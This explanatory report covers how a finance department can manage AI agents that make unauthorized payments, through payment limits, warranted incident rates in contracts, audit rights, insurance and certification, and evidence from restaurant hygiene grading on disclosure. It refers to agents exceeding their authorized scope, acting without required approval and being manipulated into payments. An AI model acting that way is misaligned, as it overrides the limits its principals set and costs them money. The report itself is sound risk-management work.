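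A payment limit is especially useful against large losses because the department doesn't have to know how likely they are. Suppose 200 invoices a month exceed $20,000, and a clerk reviews them for $400 in total. If the clerk would catch 80% of wrong $500,000 transfers, the review pays for itself as long as such transfers would otherwise happen more than once in 50 million invoices, a rate too low for any affordable test to measure.

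### Putting the rate in a contract

A vendor's published rate is more useful to a buyer if the vendor has to pay when the rate turns out to be wrong. The department could ask A to warrant a rate of 2 per 10,000, using the same definition and exposure unit as A's disclosure. It would then need a threshold for deciding when A has broken the warranty.

A threshold of 10 unauthorized payments a month would be unfair to A, because at a true rate of 2 per 10,000, chance alone would push its count above 10 in about 42% of months. With a threshold of 15, A would breach the contract by chance in only about 5% of months. If its rate rose to 5 per 10,000, it would exceed 15 in about 98% of months. These figures assume independent errors, and clustered errors would cause more breaches by chance.

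The contract also has to specify who counts the unauthorized payments. If staff notice only half of them, an agent with a true rate of 5 per 10,000 will exceed the threshold in only about one month in five. The department therefore needs the right to audit A's logs, and A needs the right to dispute individual cases.

A warranted rate applies to one version of the agent, so the contract should require A to announce any change of model, scaffold or instructions and rerun an agreed set of risky invoices on the new version before the change takes effect. TermScout's *What Buyers Actually Want to Know About Your AI Terms* similarly advises vendors to define a "material change" and notify customers before making one. If the new version fails, the department could keep the old one or end the contract without a penalty.

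Current contracts seldom promise this much. A set of figures on AI contracts comes from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, used its data to compare AI vendors' contracts with those for other online software:

| Contract term | AI vendors | Other online software |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
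| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Only the first of the two 17% figures concerns a product warranty. Mack doesn't say how many AI contracts the sample contained, and TermScout has a commercial interest in showing that contracts need checking, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Liability caps were nearly as common for other software, so AI vendors differed mainly in how rarely they offered warranties. This rarity matters because a documentation warranty could make an incident rate binding if the vendor's documentation stated the rate.

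Audit rights are becoming standard in AI contracts, while accuracy warranties are still in dispute, according to ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026). Business Law Today (2024) recommends that buyers ask vendors to warrant performance and accuracy and to cover some of the buyer's liability. Mack reports that vendors object that rigid warranties are hard to enforce because AI is probabilistic. A threshold that allows for chance, like the one above, answers much of that objection.

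A low liability cap reduces what a vendor's warranty is worth. According to TermScout, vendors typically cap liability at the customer's subscription fees. If A charges 30 cents per invoice and caps its liability at a year's fees, or $180,000, a wrong transfer of $500,000 could still cost the department $320,000. That warranty would cover ordinary errors, but the department would need a payment limit or insurance for losses above the cap.

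### Insurance and certification in 2026

Insurers long covered AI losses by default because their policies didn't mention AI, but that is changing. Lyons reports that in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. In *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, a lawyer told Jergler (2026) that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these forms.

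The ISO forms probably matter little for unauthorized payments. A company that sends its own money to the wrong account has suffered a financial loss, not an injury or property damage, so it would more likely claim on its cyber or crime policy. Many such policies may not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers do not address AI, which could lead to disputed claims. Broad exclusions could also create "real confusion and uncertainty," according to the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, quoted in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). The department should ask its insurer in writing whether it covers payments made by an agent.

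Some insurers now sell policies for agents. From January 1, 2027, Cowbell will cover US businesses when an agent exceeds its authorized scope or acts without required approval, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Those conditions are close to two of the four faults in the department's definition, exceeded limits and missing approvals. Cowbell may also reimburse a business for money it can't recover after manipulation, unapproved actions or control failures. A simple duplicate payment might not qualify, so the department should check the policy's wording against each fault. The announcement doesn't describe how Cowbell will set premiums.

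The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is the insurance company most closely associated with testing agents. It launched in 2025 with a standard, audits and liability coverage, Fortune (2025) reported. The standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls, and AIUC retests certified agents every quarter. Certified companies receive an audit report that includes the evaluation results, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. A buyer should ask for that report, because the certificate alone doesn't give an incident rate.

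In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, since the vendor chooses what to certify. Vendor A might certify an agent that only drafts payments and sell the department one that sends them. Buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

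Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would bear losses on certified agents. How much that reassures a buyer depends on how much of each loss AIUC keeps rather than passes to other insurers.

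AIUC employees, including the lead author, helped write *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which disclosed this conflict of interest. The paper proposes using test results to price insurance until insurers have enough claims data:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared-loss risk) / (1 − profit margin).

The first three factors give the expected loss, and the next three adjust it for safeguards, industry and shared failures. If the adjustments are 0.9, 1.3 and 1.2, and the insurer wants a 20% margin, the premium would be about $7,000 a month for A's agent and $17,600 for B's. That difference of about $10,500 exceeds the $6,000 difference in expected losses, so a buyer who insured every loss at these prices would have a stronger reason to choose A.

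Munich Re, which has insured AI models since 2018, is the clearest example of an insurer that already prices AI this way. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium, and the company uses past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. Munich Re can also back a vendor's guarantee, for instance by paying for fraud that a detection model misses. The Royal Gazette reports that Mosaic Insurance and Munich Re offer up to €15 million of cover that pays when a model misses an agreed accuracy target, which they set separately for each risk.

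Accuracy differs from an agent's rate of unauthorized actions, though, and there doesn't yet seem to be a public price list based on that rate. Other insurers give discounts for good safeguards, which is less direct evidence. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cyber insurers take up to 25% off for strong security, and nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering reports. If an insurer offered A a discount, the department should ask whether it was for a measured rate or for certain safeguards.

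According to the paper, insurers currently limit their exposure to shared AI failures with exclusions and payout caps in the tens of millions of dollars. A single department would rarely need a larger payout, but an exclusion for failures at the model's developer could leave the department uninsured for a faulty model update.

### Does disclosure change what people buy?

The case for publishing incident rates depends on buyers using them and vendors responding. Restaurant hygiene grades are a well-known test of this. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced cards showing each restaurant's grade, and by the end of the year most cities in the county required restaurants to display them. Restaurants were already being inspected, so researchers could study the effect of making the results easy to see.

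Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection results with the tax records of 13,544 restaurants. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterward, an A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%. Inspectors might have become more lenient, so the researchers also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness and found the cards had reduced them by 20%.

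The finding about hospital admissions is now in serious doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history hit Southern California before the grading began. Admissions would have fallen anyway as the outbreak ended. They found the same apparent effect when they applied the same analysis to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

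Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintain that admissions fell compared with the rest of California, but concede that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles cards might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak explains the pattern without any such effect.

The dispute also shows that the effect of disclosure on rare harm is hard to measure. *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* (2017), an earlier version of Ho and colleagues' paper, explains that a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions, so a short study can easily find an effect that isn't there. Better methods avoid this problem but can't detect even substantial effects. A study of whether published incident rates reduce very large wrong transfers would face the same difficulty.

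The evidence that disclosure affects customers is stronger, because the 5% difference in revenue comes from tax records rather than hospital data. In a later study with similar results, *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with Yelp and San Francisco to post hygiene scores online. People's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores, and a prominent warning reduced those intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received a warning were also less likely to get a second one.

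How a regulator produces the grades also matters. *Fudging the Nudge*, which covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found weaknesses in the design and practice of restaurant grading. Agent ratings could easily have worse weaknesses, because vendors often choose which configuration to test, whereas a county's inspectors visit every restaurant. A hygiene grade also describes the restaurant where the customer will eat, but most public tables rate a model that the buyer will use in a different deployment.

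Some cities in Los Angeles County let restaurants decide whether to display their cards, and Jin and Leslie found that the effect on hygiene there was only slightly different from the effect where display was compulsory. This is encouraging for buyers who have no law to rely on, but it is weak evidence for voluntary disclosure because the restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory. Large buyers could create a similar expectation by agreeing on one disclosure format and announcing that they will soon require it.

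Supporters of agent testing often cite car crash tests as another precedent. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune that independent bodies, not Toyota, test how cars perform in crashes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how insurers paid for crash tests and pushed carmakers to adopt automatic emergency braking. This history doesn't show how many people chose a car by its crash rating, but it suggests that ratings can improve a product even if few customers read them. If insurers charged more to cover B's agent, B would have a reason to reduce the agent's unauthorized payments, even if finance departments compared only the total cost.
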